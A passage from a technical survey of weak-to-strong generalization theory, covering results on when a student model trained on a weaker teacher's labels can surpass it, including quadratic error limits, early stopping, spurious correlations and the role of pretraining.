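The shortfall depends on the true answers, so Xue and colleagues replaced it with the largest value it could take for any answers of a given overall size. Calculating this maximum requires only the two models' features. They tested whether the maximum tracks the student's error across different teachers for the same student.

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | What the student trains |
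|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three sets of molecular properties | Last layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Two sets of ethical judgments | Last layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three setups. Among the smaller teachers of Qwen-7B, the size of a teacher's internal representations predicted its student's error poorly, but the measure still predicted it well. The measure also worked for a fully finetuned model, even though the theory assumes fixed features. Xue and colleagues used the pretrained model's activations as a stand-in for those features.

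The measure has settings that determine which features count as main ones and how strongly training regularizes the weights. For Qwen-7B, the researchers tried 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the best, but choosing the best requires the true labels that the measure is meant to replace. The lowest rank correlation across all combinations was around 0.6 on each of the three datasets, which is a fairer estimate of what someone without labels could expect. The tests also used the student's error, not its gain over the teacher. A better teacher misses less of the truth and so tends to score well, so the measure may partly reflect the teachers' quality.

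### Similar models make poorer supervisors

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and others compared models' answers instead of their features. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and full agreement, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure, CAPA, does this calculation with the models' output probabilities. It still needs some true labels to estimate each model's accuracy, which determines the agreement expected from independent mistakes.

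The researchers paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the OpenAI language tasks. The more similar a student was to its teacher before this training, the less it improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy, since a student that starts far behind its teacher both differs more from it and has more to learn. After controlling for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but means that similarity accounts for only about 12% of the variation the gap leaves unexplained.

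The direction of this result agrees with the variance formula, but the two papers were concurrent, so the result did not test a prior prediction. The result may also have a different cause. Dong and colleagues assume that the student's features can already express the truth, whereas Goel and others propose that teachers pass on knowledge that their students lack. In their experiments, students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right and the student got wrong even after training on true labels. They attribute this entirely to the teacher's knowledge, but some of it could be chance, since two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes.

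On either account, if two supervisors are equally accurate, a developer should prefer the one whose mistakes are less like the student's. That choice may become harder, because Goel and others found that among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Models acting as judges also favor models similar to themselves. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All of these results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the harm, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

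### When the examples change

The variance formula assumes that the teacher's labelled examples and the student's unlabelled ones come from the same source. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) drops that assumption. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in most of the data but doesn't determine the right answer. For example, photos of cows usually show pastures and photos of camels usually show deserts, so a model may learn to identify the animal by the background. Photos of cows in deserts and camels in pastures form a minority group.

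In their model, both teacher and student can express the truth exactly, but the teacher's features mix the animal with the background in more dimensions than the student's do. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data and $\eta_u$ its share of the data that the teacher labels for the student. Liu and colleagues derived the errors of both models in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. If the two shares are equal, the student always beats its teacher given enough weak labels, and the gain is larger when the two models represent the background differently. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink as $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$ grows, and the student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited weak labels.

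Ordinary regression has a similar squared term. When a straight line is fitted to noisy points, the variance of its predictions grows with the squared distance from the average of those points. A teacher trained on few photos of cows in deserts has only a noisy estimate of how the background matters. When the student's data contain many such photos, the error in that estimate biases the weak labels in a consistent direction, and a student that fits more of these labels learns that bias more precisely.

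This failure seriously limits the result for matched data, because it occurs even though both models are capable of the task. Mismatched data are also likely where weak supervision is most needed, because people can reliably answer mainly the examples they find easy. The mix of examples a teacher learns from will therefore often differ from the mix its student has to handle.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data and on image benchmarks such as Waterbirds, which places land and water birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds. The results agreed with the theory. Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for mismatched data. After the usual weak-to-strong training, the student trains again on only the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The method doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. It consistently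 and substantially outperformed ordinary weak-to-strong training across 10 teacher-student pairs.

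## How far a student can surpass its teacher

The students in the OpenAI experiments were larger than their teachers and had more pretraining, so the results could not show whether size alone was enough for a student to surpass its teacher. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied students with no pretraining whose only advantage is width. They proved that such a student can remove nearly all of its teacher's error. They also proved a limit on the improvement, which applies to many other students, including some with pretrained features.

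### A student that is only wider

A random-feature network has two layers. The first layer's units have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only how much each unit contributes to the output. The teacher's and student's units come from the same distribution, but the student has many more than the teacher's few. The theorems assume the student has infinitely many units.

The teacher trains on unlimited true answers until it reaches the lowest squared error its units allow, so its remaining error comes entirely from having too few units. The student then trains on unlimited predictions from the teacher, starting from the function that outputs zero everywhere. Medvedev and colleagues scale the task so that this function has an error of 1. Let $L_{TE}$ be the teacher's true error and $L_{ST}$ the student's.

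This student can express everything its teacher can, so it copies the teacher exactly unless training stops early.

### What early stopping filters out

Any function in this model is a sum of fixed patterns, which the student learns independently and at different speeds. The speed $\lambda_k$ of pattern $k$ depends on how strongly the random units respond to it, and the list of speeds is the model's spectrum. If the teacher's function contains an amount $w_k$ of pattern $k$, the student's function at training time $t$ contains

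$$\left(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\right)w_k.$$

Every amount starts at zero and rises towards the teacher's value, and the fast patterns reach it first. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the fast patterns are simple ones such as linear functions, and the slow ones are complicated polynomials.

A teacher with few units cannot pick out one pattern at a time, because each unit mixes fast and slow patterns. When the teacher combines its units to fit a truth made of fast patterns, it also adds slow patterns that are not in the truth. A student that stops training at the right moment has learned the fast patterns but very little of the slow ones.

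Suppose the true function is a single pattern with speed 1 and size 1. The teacher's function contains that pattern at size 0.9, plus stray patterns with speed 0.001 and a combined size of 0.3. The teacher's error is (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3² = 0.10.

| Training time | Amount of the true pattern | Size of the stray patterns | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.0003 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
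| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.100 |

At time 7 the student has only a tenth of its teacher's error. The remaining error is the teacher's shortfall in the true pattern, which the student copies because it can't detect the shortfall from the weak labels. By time 10,000 the student has reproduced the teacher.

The spectrum could explain the early peak in accuracy that Burns and colleagues found, but a developer can't tell from it when to stop training, because the best time depends on which patterns the ground truth contains.

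### How much the student gains

In the example, the student's lowest error is close to the square of its teacher's. This is because a teacher whose minimised error is $L_{TE}$ contains exactly $1-L_{TE}$ of the truth. A student that filters out everything else falls short of the truth by $L_{TE}$, so its error is $L_{TE}^2$.

Medvedev and colleagues proved that random networks can achieve this rate. Their first case is a linear network, whose units compute plain weighted sums of the inputs. The inputs have $k$ strong coordinates and a great many faint ones, and the truth depends only on the strong ones. With a suitable stopping time, and with probability at least 0.99,

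$$L_{ST}\le\tilde{O}\left(k\,L_{TE}^2\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithms. In simulations with teachers of 128 to 4,096 units, the student's error followed a power of the teacher's with a fitted exponent of 2.03.

In that theorem, both errors shrink to zero as the networks grow. A companion theorem keeps the teacher's error fixed while the network and the task grow together, and gives $L_{ST}\le 100\,L_{TE}^2$. Because of the factor of 100, this bound guarantees an improvement only when the teacher's error is below 0.01.

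The second case is a ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The truth is a polynomial with only even powers, possibly plus a linear function. If the teacher has $M$ units, the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's, $L_{ST}/L_{TE}$, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$, apart from logarithmic factors. In more than 200 dimensions, the teacher's error is at least of order $M^{-1.02}$, so $1/\sqrt{M}$ is at most of order $L_{TE}^{0.49}$, and the student's error is at most of order $L_{TE}^{1.49}$.

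That exponent depends on Gaussian universality, the unproved assumption that the errors would stay the same if Gaussian random numbers replaced the values of the patterns. Numerical tests in several settings support it. The linear result does not need the assumption, because its inputs are already Gaussian. A simulation of the ReLU network in 32 dimensions gave an exponent of 1.85, which suggested that 1.49 was too low.

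### The quadratic limit

No student in this framework can do much better than squaring its teacher's error. This limit assumes *shrinkage optimality*, which means that multiplying all of a trained predictor's outputs by a number between 0 and 1 would not improve its fit to its training labels. Minimising squared error over all weighted sums of some features produces such a predictor, because its scaled-down versions are also weighted sums of those features. Gradient descent from zero also produces one, no matter when it is stopped, as does training with any convex penalty that is smallest at zero.

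Suppose the teacher is shrinkage-optimal for the truth and the student is shrinkage-optimal for the teacher's predictions. Then

$$L_{ST}\ge\frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L_{TE}}-\sqrt{1-L_{TE}}\right)^2}{4}\ge\frac34L_{TE}^2.$$

The limit on how far a student can surpass its teacher applies whatever features the student uses, even pretrained features that suit the task perfectly. It does not apply to a student that starts training from a pretrained predictor instead of from zero.

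The bound follows from geometry. Let $f$ be the truth, $w$ the teacher and $s$ the student. Write $\langle a,b\rangle$ for the average of $a$ times $b$ over all inputs and $|a|^2$ for $\langle a,a\rangle$, with $|f|=1$. If shrinking $w$ slightly does not bring it closer to $f$, then $|w|^2\le\langle w,f\rangle$. The teacher's error is $L_{TE}=|w|^2-2\langle w,f\rangle+1$, so $|w|^2\le 1-L_{TE}$, which means a teacher with a large error must have small outputs.

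The same condition for the student is $|s|^2\le\langle s,w\rangle$, which places $s$ inside the ball whose diameter runs from zero to $w$. The distance from $f$ to $s$ is therefore at least the distance from $f$ to the centre of the ball, minus its radius:

$$\sqrt{L_{ST}}\ge\left|f-\tfrac12w\right|-\tfrac12|w|=\sqrt{\frac{1+L_{TE}}{2}-\frac{|w|^2}{4}}-\frac{|w|}{2}.$$

The right side falls as $|w|$ grows, so it is smallest when $|w|^2=1-L_{TE}$. Substituting that value and squaring gives the theorem.

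For a teacher error of 0.1, the lower limit on the student's error is (1.1402 − 0.9487)²/4 = 0.0092. For a teacher error of 0.9, it is (1.9235 − 0.3162)²/4 = 0.646. A student can therefore have less than a tenth of a good teacher's error, but it cannot be good if its teacher has barely learned anything, at least as measured by squared error.

| Teacher's error | Lowest error for one student | Lowest error for a chain of students | Highest PGR for one student |
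|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.0092 | 0.0026 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.086 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.646 | 0.468 | 28% |

The last column calculates PGR from squared errors and assumes that a student trained on true labels would make no error. PGR is then $1-L_{ST}/L_{TE}$, which approaches 1 whenever the student's error shrinks faster than its teacher's. If the student's error is the square of its teacher's, PGR is $1-L_{TE}$, so it can approach 1 as teachers improve without the student breaking the limit. Medvedev and colleagues consider PGR too coarse a measure because a value near 1 does not show whether the student's error is the square of the teacher's or much larger.

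#### A chain of students

A developer might try to get past the limit by training a second student on the first one's predictions, a third on the second's, and so on. The bound above does not cover this, because the second student need not be shrinkage-optimal for the original teacher. However, shrinkage optimality also implies that a student's outputs are no larger overall than its teacher's, and this property does pass down the chain. Every student in it therefore has a size of at most $\sqrt{1-L_{TE}}$, while the truth has a size of 1, so

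$$L_{ST}\ge\left(1-\sqrt{1-L_{TE}}\right)^2\ge\frac14L_{TE}^2.$$

A chain of students may do better than a single student, but only by a constant factor. With ideal features, a long chain could come close to this lower limit, because each small turn towards the truth loses almost no size, but choosing those features would require knowing the truth.

### Truths that need different stopping times

In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette determined the exact rate for ReLU networks on a sphere, where patterns are grouped by degree (linear functions have degree 1, quadratic functions degree 2, and so on). In $d$ dimensions, the time needed to learn a pattern of degree $k$ grows like $d^{k+1}$. In 100 dimensions, a pattern of degree 4 therefore takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as one of degree 2, ignoring constants.

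If the truth has a single degree and the teacher has enough units to learn it, a student whose training stops at the right time has an error on the order of the square of its teacher's, as in the linear case. For a truth of degree 2 and a teacher with $d^3$ units, the teacher's error is of order $1/d$ and the student's is of order $1/d^2$. The result extends to other common activation functions.

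For ReLU networks, the quadratic rate still depends on Gaussian universality. Oliveira and Paquette prove their theorems for formulas that approximate the two errors, and assume that the random network's errors approach those formulas as $d$ grows. Their simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

The student does not have to stop at a precise time. For a truth of degree 2 and a teacher with $d^7$ units, the student squares its teacher's error whether it stops after learning degree 2 or degree 4. If it goes on to degree 6, the exponent falls from 2 to 1.4, and if it reaches degree 8, its error rate is no better than the teacher's. The teacher's errors lie mostly in the degrees near the edge of its capacity, so the student avoids most of them if it stops before learning those degrees.

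When the true function mixes several degrees, there can be no stopping time at which the student reaches the quadratic rate. Suppose the function is almost entirely of degree 2, with a small degree-4 part whose squared size is of order $d^{-5}$, and the teacher has $d^5$ units. The teacher's error $L_{TE}$ is of order $d^{-3}$, so the quadratic rate would give $d^{-6}$. A student that stops before learning degree 4 misses the small part, which adds error of order $d^{-5}$. A student that trains long enough to learn that part also copies the teacher's degree-4 mistakes about the main part, which add about as much error. The best possible error is therefore of order $d^{-5}$, or $L_{TE}^{5/3}$, even though each part alone would allow the quadratic rate.

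The student gains much less if the teacher lacks the capacity to learn part of the target function. When the teacher has $d^3$ units and the target has a degree-4 part whose squared size is of order $1/d$, the teacher learns the main part and misses the degree-4 part. The teacher's error still tends to zero as $d$ grows, because the missing part shrinks. But no stopping time lets the student improve on that error by more than a constant factor, because early stopping can only remove what the teacher added by mistake, and the degree-4 part stays missing.

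### A teacher close to guessing

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai prove that a student can approach perfect accuracy when its teacher is barely better than a coin toss, which seems to break the limit.

They study yes-or-no questions whose true answer is the sign of the data along one hidden direction. The teacher trains on $n$ true labels and then labels $n^u$ new examples, with $u>1$. Both models have far more features than training examples, and both fit their training labels exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. Each model's features vary strongly along some directions and weakly along many others. The hidden direction is among the strong ones for both models, but the student's features vary more strongly along it than the teacher's do. The student can express everything the teacher can, so it could imitate the teacher perfectly.

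Three exponents describe the student. It has $n^p$ features and $n^r$ favoured directions, and the favoured directions account for a share $n^{-q}$ of the total variance. The teacher has its own exponents $p_w$, $q_w$ and $r_w$. Under some conditions, which include $u<q+r$, the outcome depends on whether $u$ exceeds the threshold

$$u^*=q_w+r_w-\min\{1-r,\;p+1-2(q+r)\}.$$

As $n$ grows, the student's error rate tends to zero above the threshold and to one half below it. The teacher's error rate tends to one half whenever $p_w+1<2(q_w+r_w)$, and in some settings where this holds, the student's error rate still tends to zero.

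For example, if both models have $n^2$ features and $n^{0.3}$ favoured directions, with $q=1$ for the student and $q_w=1.3$ for the teacher, the teacher's accuracy tends towards that of guessing, because 3 is less than 3.2. The threshold is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, so with 10,000 true labels, and ignoring constants, the student needs about $10{,}000^{1.2}$, or 63,000, weak labels to do better than guessing. The theorem covers this example up to about 158,000 weak labels.

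In simulations with 50 true labels, the teacher's accuracy stayed close to chance, while the student's rose gradually as it received more weak labels. Wu and Sahai explain that the sharp change appears only in the limit of large $n$, and only if the hidden direction lines up exactly with one of the favoured directions, which rarely happens in practice. They expect, but have not proved, that there is a third phase if the student's features also give moderate weight to the direction of the teacher's mistakes. In this phase, the student would imitate its teacher.

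#### Squared error and accuracy

Medvedev and colleagues conclude that a student cannot learn to predict with small error from a teacher that is only slightly better than chance. The two results are still compatible, because one concerns squared error and the other concerns only whether the answer has the right sign. This is an inference from the two papers' definitions, and neither paper proves it.

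Suppose the true answers are +1 and −1, and the teacher gets the sign right 54% of the time, with mistakes that the student can average away. Let the teacher output +0.08 or −0.08, the size that minimizes its squared error, which is then 0.994. A student that averages away the mistakes produces outputs of size 0.08 × (0.54 − 0.46) = 0.0064, always with the right sign. This student is 100% accurate, but its outputs are so far from +1 and −1 that its squared error is 0.987, well above the lower limit of 0.917 for this teacher.

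The same thing happens in the classification model, where the student's accuracy depends only on the ratio of signal to contamination in its predictions. As the weak labels become almost unrelated to the truth, the signal the student can extract from them tends to zero, but the student still approaches perfect accuracy if the contamination shrinks faster.

The quadratic limit therefore does not restrict accuracy, the measure used in the OpenAI experiments. Even for squared error, part of the limit concerns only the scale of the outputs. If the true answers are known to be +1 and −1, the student's outputs can be rounded to those values, which reduces the squared error in the example to zero. Rounding adds no information about individual answers, but it violates the limit's premise, because the rounded student fits its teacher's predictions less well than a version with scaled-down outputs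 would.

Unlike the result for wider students, the classification result requires the student to have better features than the teacher. If their features are identical in this model and the teacher's accuracy approaches that of random guessing, the student's does too.

### Teachers that have fitted noise

The limit also assumes that the teacher is shrinkage-optimal for the truth. A teacher meets this condition if, across all the inputs to which it gives the same answer, the true answers average to that answer. A teacher that has fitted noise in its training data often doesn't meet it, because its outputs are too large.

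In one example in the plane used for the misfit theorem, the truth is at (1, 0), the teacher is at (1, 0.9), and the student is confined to the horizontal axis. The teacher's error is 0.81 and the student's is zero. The limit would require the student's error to be at least 0.50, but it doesn't apply here because scaling the teacher down to 55% of its size would cut the teacher's error to 0.45. The gains that Dong and colleagues derived from label noise can exceed the limit in the same way.

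Moniri and Hassani worked out when this kind of excess helps the student in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). In their model, teacher and student both use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights and so pulls predictions towards zero. The best $\lambda$ for the teacher is $\lambda^*=\sigma^2 d/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $d$ the number of features and $n$ the number of true labels. With 500 features, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, $\lambda^*$ is 0.25.

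If the teacher's penalty is at or above $\lambda^*$, the student never beats the teacher, because the teacher has already shrunk the signal enough or too much and a penalised student can only shrink it further. If the teacher's penalty is below $\lambda^*$, a student with more weak labels than features beats the teacher by using a small penalty of its own. A student with fewer weak labels than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some settings no penalty works.

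This fits the quadratic limit well. With unlimited weak labels, the student in this model is a scaled-down copy of its teacher, so the condition that the teacher's penalty is at least $\lambda^*$ amounts to shrinkage optimality. The student therefore adds only the regularization that the teacher should have had.

### Effects on scaling laws

A scaling law describes how error falls as the number of examples grows, usually as a power of that number. Whether weak-to-strong training can improve the exponent depends on what it is compared with.

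*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) compares students trained on a teacher's labels with students trained on the same number of true labels. The students are linear models trained without regularization. When there are fewer examples than features, some teachers' labels produce better students than true labels do. A student that fits few examples with the smallest possible weights underestimates the important features, and a teacher can compensate by exaggerating those features and playing down the faint ones. Labels from a teacher that leaves out the faintest features can also be better than true labels. When there are more examples than features, no teacher's labels produce a better student than true labels do.

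Ildiz and colleagues show that even the best possible teacher doesn't change the exponent that sets how fast a student's error falls with the number of labels, $n$. In one of their settings, the ideal teacher lowers the error at every $n$, but the error still falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Designing the ideal teacher also requires knowing the ground truth. When they finetuned an image classifier on labels from three small networks, it beat all three but not a copy trained on true labels.

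In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compared the student with its teacher and found that the exponent can improve. If a teacher uses too small a penalty on noisy labels, its error may stay constant however many labels it gets. A well-tuned student of that teacher can still reach the fastest rate any method can guarantee. In one case that rate is $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of true labels, so eight times as many labels cut the error to a quarter.

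Here the teacher's error stays constant while the student's tends to zero, which the quadratic limit would rule out if it applied. It does not apply because the teacher's function is roughly the truth plus noise of constant size, so scaling that function down would reduce its error. As with the classification result, this explanation is an inference and does not come from the paper.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no student can improve on the exponent of an optimally tuned teacher. A developer who can retrain the teacher with a better penalty would get the same rate without a student. A student's improvement therefore matters only when nobody can retrain the teacher, as may be the case with human supervisors.

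Their theorems also imply that the "strong" student sometimes has to be the smaller model. If the teacher's error comes mainly from noise and weak labels are unlimited, the student can improve the exponent only if it has fewer features than its teacher. It needs more features than its teacher when the teacher's error comes mainly from having too few. In that case the exponent can improve even if the true labels contain no noise, but only if the true function is smooth enough and the model sizes and penalties fall within a narrow range.

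### Other sources of regularization

A shortage of labels or features can keep a student from copying everything, as early stopping and penalties do. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that a wider student can beat its teacher even when trained to full convergence with no penalty. The scarcer of the two resources, weak labels or student features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. Adding more of the other only makes the student's estimates less noisy. In one regime the student beats its teacher only with an intermediate number of weak labels, and in another only above a certain width. Early stopping is therefore essential with unlimited labels and an infinitely wide student, but not in general. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) treats the number of training steps as the restriction, and proves that a student trained for fewer steps than its teacher can filter out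 noise in the slow patterns.

These restrictions all limit what the student takes from the teacher, but a student can also contribute something of its own through the form of its penalty. Moniri and Hassani analysed a student whose penalty is lighter along one direction learned in pretraining. The student can beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty, but only if that direction is close enough to the truth.

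Moniri and Hassani also studied networks whose first layer is trained, on a task with an easy part and a hard part. After one step of gradient descent, the teacher has learned the easy part but not the hard one. A student that learned the hard part in pretraining learns the easy part from the teacher's labels in one step and retains the hard part. The theorem shows that the student's weights align with both parts, but it doesn't show that the student's error is lower. It also covers only one step, and they warn that much longer training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard part.

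## What pretraining contributes and when weak labels mislead

Burns and colleagues conjectured that weak labels mainly elicit abilities the student already has. They argued that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for.

The evidence from Burns and colleagues was indirect. On seven language tasks, they tried prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With five correct examples, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after finetuning on true labels, so they could already do those tasks. Accuracy was lower when the examples had weak labels, but the largest models still did at least as well as with plain finetuning on weak labels. Burns and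 colleagues suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than finetuning.

### Inheriting features or inheriting a predictor

A theory can model pretraining in two ways. The student may inherit features but get a new output layer, which outputs zero for every input until training on the weak labels adjusts it. Or the student may inherit a working predictor, which training on the weak labels then modifies.

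The quadratic limit covers only the first case. Suppose the teacher meets the limit's conditions and has a true error of 0.9, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. A student with a new output layer then has an error of at least 0.646, however good its features are. A student that starts with an error of 0.04 can stay near 0.04 if training stops after a few steps. The limit doesn't apply to this student because its outputs are much larger than the teacher's, so shrinking them would improve its fit to the weak labels. Its advantage lasts only if training is short or penalises movement away from the starting point. A linear student trained to convergence on unlimited labels reaches the same function wherever it started.

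In these experiments, a student that beats its teacher after weak training may already have been better before training. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, therefore propose a stricter standard: the trained student must also outperform the same model without weak supervision. Burns and colleagues don't make that comparison in their main results, although their prompting tests come close to it.

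### Learning one task and keeping the others

Two papers from May 2026 put elicitation into a mathematical model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a reward model whose score is a sum of contributions from several tasks. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and each task depends on the input only through its component along one hidden direction $\theta_k$:

$$r(x)=\sum_k r_k(\theta_k\cdot x).$$

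The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of units for each task. Pretraining has narrowed each hidden direction to a subspace of $s$ dimensions, with $s$ much smaller than $d$, but has not determined the direction itself. The teacher is a small network that has learned only the target task.

The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them in the target task's subspace, and the teacher scores them. The student then updates its first layer one example at a time, using a nonlinear transformation of the scores. The main theorem is that about $s^{3/2}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a constant fraction of the target units to point almost exactly along the hidden direction. It requires the teacher's errors and the share of off-task inputs to be at most of order $1/\sqrt{s}$, and the target function to give the same value for $t$ and $-t$.

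One simulation used $d=1{,}024$ and $s=128$, which makes $s^{3/2}$ about 1,450. The target units that started with the right signs and enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps. Ordinary finetuning on true labels, with inputs from all directions, should take about 100 million steps by the paper's estimate, and it had not converged after 20 million.

Weak-to-strong training can also preserve the student's other abilities. Units that serve another task keep their direction, up to a small loss, if they overlap little with the target's subspace and if their task has more units than the target or contributes less to the score. Under ordinary finetuning, by contrast, when another task resembles the target, many of its units turn to the target's direction before the target's own units have learned it. In the simulation, where the two tasks' directions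 had a correlation of 0.3, the second task's units stayed aligned with their own direction under weak-to-strong training but reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target's direction under ordinary finetuning.

This advantage comes from the choice of inputs and the transformation of the scores, not from the weakness of the labels. A flawless teacher would also satisfy the theorem's conditions and give a tighter guarantee. The student's guaranteed alignment is never better than its teacher's, so the theorem does not prove that the student becomes better than its teacher at the target task. The student surpasses its teacher only by learning that task while retaining its abilities on other tasks.

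The theory proves even that only for the directions to which the units respond, and it does not cover training of the output layer. Training that layer by the usual method would push the output weights for every other task towards zero, because the teacher's scores contain no information about those tasks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests penalising changes to these weights but does not analyse this approach.

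### Starting close to the truth

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the student a starting predictor instead. The true answer is $f(v\cdot x)$, where $v$ is a hidden direction of length 1, and the student predicts $f(w\cdot x)$ with its own direction $w$. Pretraining finds the direction along which unlabelled data vary most, and the student starts with $w$ set to that direction.

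Without such a start, the student fails. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the true one. For the difficult functions in this model, the student cannot amplify that correlation with a number of examples proportional to $d$, even when all the labels are correct.

The main theorem concerns the region where $w\cdot v$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. Let $g(w)$ be the gradient of the student's average loss on the weak labels. Within the region,

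$$\langle g(w),\,w-v\rangle\ge\mu\,|w-v|^2-\varphi\,|w-v|.$$

Here $\mu$ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, and $\varphi$ is the most that the teacher's errors can shift the gradient. The pull is stronger than the shift when the student is more than $\varphi/\mu$ from the truth. A student that starts in the region therefore stays there with high probability. The bound on its expected squared distance from the truth starts at $2-2\tau$ and falls towards $2\varphi^2/\mu^2$ plus a term for the noise of individual training steps.

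The theorem assumes that the main direction of the data stands out from the noise and lies close to the truth, that the teacher's errors are small relative to $\mu$, and that the training steps are small. For three example functions, the proof guarantees a region extending only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, though in simulations the region could extend to about 50 degrees.

Yao and colleagues present this as the mechanism by which students surpass their teachers, but their bound contains no comparison with the teacher. One can derive the comparison from the inequality. The teacher fits its own labels perfectly, so the gradient is zero at the teacher's direction. If the teacher is in the region, its squared distance from the truth is therefore at most $\varphi^2/\mu^2$. This is at most half of the student's floor, so the theorem cannot guarantee a gain. If the teacher is outside the region,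 the student ends up closer to the truth, but it was already closer at the start. Up to that point, the weak labels had supplied only one bit of information, the choice between the pretrained direction and its opposite, so this is elicitation and almost all of the credit belongs to pretraining.

Yao and colleagues also tested real models, building students from 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved during pretraining. Teachers with a billion parameters and their students predicted which chatbot reply was preferred in two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. The earliest students, such as those built on the first 15 versions of Pythia, failed to beat their teacher. Later students did beat it, and their accuracy eventually levelled off and fluctuated. Each student had a new linear output layer on frozen features, so the experiments test inherited features rather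 than the inherited predictor in the theorem.

In one test, the accuracy of a linear classifier on each version's features accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the students were also linear classifiers on the same features.

### A student that learns new features

Yao and colleagues call pretraining essential, but they limit the claim to language models, since students without any pretraining can also surpass their teachers. The wide random networks that Medvedev and colleagues studied do so by filtering out the teacher's mistakes. Oh and colleagues proved that a small image network with random initial weights can also learn features that its teacher cannot use.

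Each of their images has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. An easy signal is a fixed pattern for each class. A hard signal is either a pattern or its negative, and both versions indicate the same class. The linear teacher must give a pattern and its negative opposite scores, so it is right half the time on images with only hard signals. The student can assign different units to the two versions. It learns both versions from images that contain an easy signal and a hard one, as in Shin and colleagues' account of overlap.

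When data are scarce, the student eventually fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. Whether this does harm depends on

$$\frac{n\,p^2\,|\nu|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p$ the share of images with both signals, $|\nu|$ the strength of the hard signal, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the size of a patch. Above one constant the student's error is close to zero. Below another, it is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only images, compared with 0.5 times for the teacher. Since $p$ is squared, halving the share of images with both signals means that the student needs four times as many labels.

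In a simulation, the teacher was 85.1% accurate. A student trained on 75 weak labels ended close to that accuracy, and one trained on 2,000 surpassed it. With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect early in training and then got worse. A test on altered handwritten digits followed a similar pattern. The student was 1.4 points below its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. However, the students' accuracy varied between runs by about as much as these differences.

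Oliveira and Paquette conclude from their model that a student "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent." This is compatible with the result from the image model. In the random networks they analyse, the weak labels contain almost no information about the part of the truth that the teacher misses. In the image model, that part often occurs together with something the teacher recognises, so correct labels do contain information about it.

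### Latent concepts

Somerstep and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, reached a less favourable conclusion about training on weak labels. A gift from OpenAI partly funded their work. They treat a language model as a mixture of latent concepts, which are hidden settings, such as a persona, that determine what kind of answer the model gives. Finetuning should move all the weight to the desired concept while keeping the strong model's competence.

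In the main example, the desired concept is to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon 7B generated a pirate-style answer that named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. This label demonstrates the desired concept but contains a factual error, and a student trained on it can learn both.

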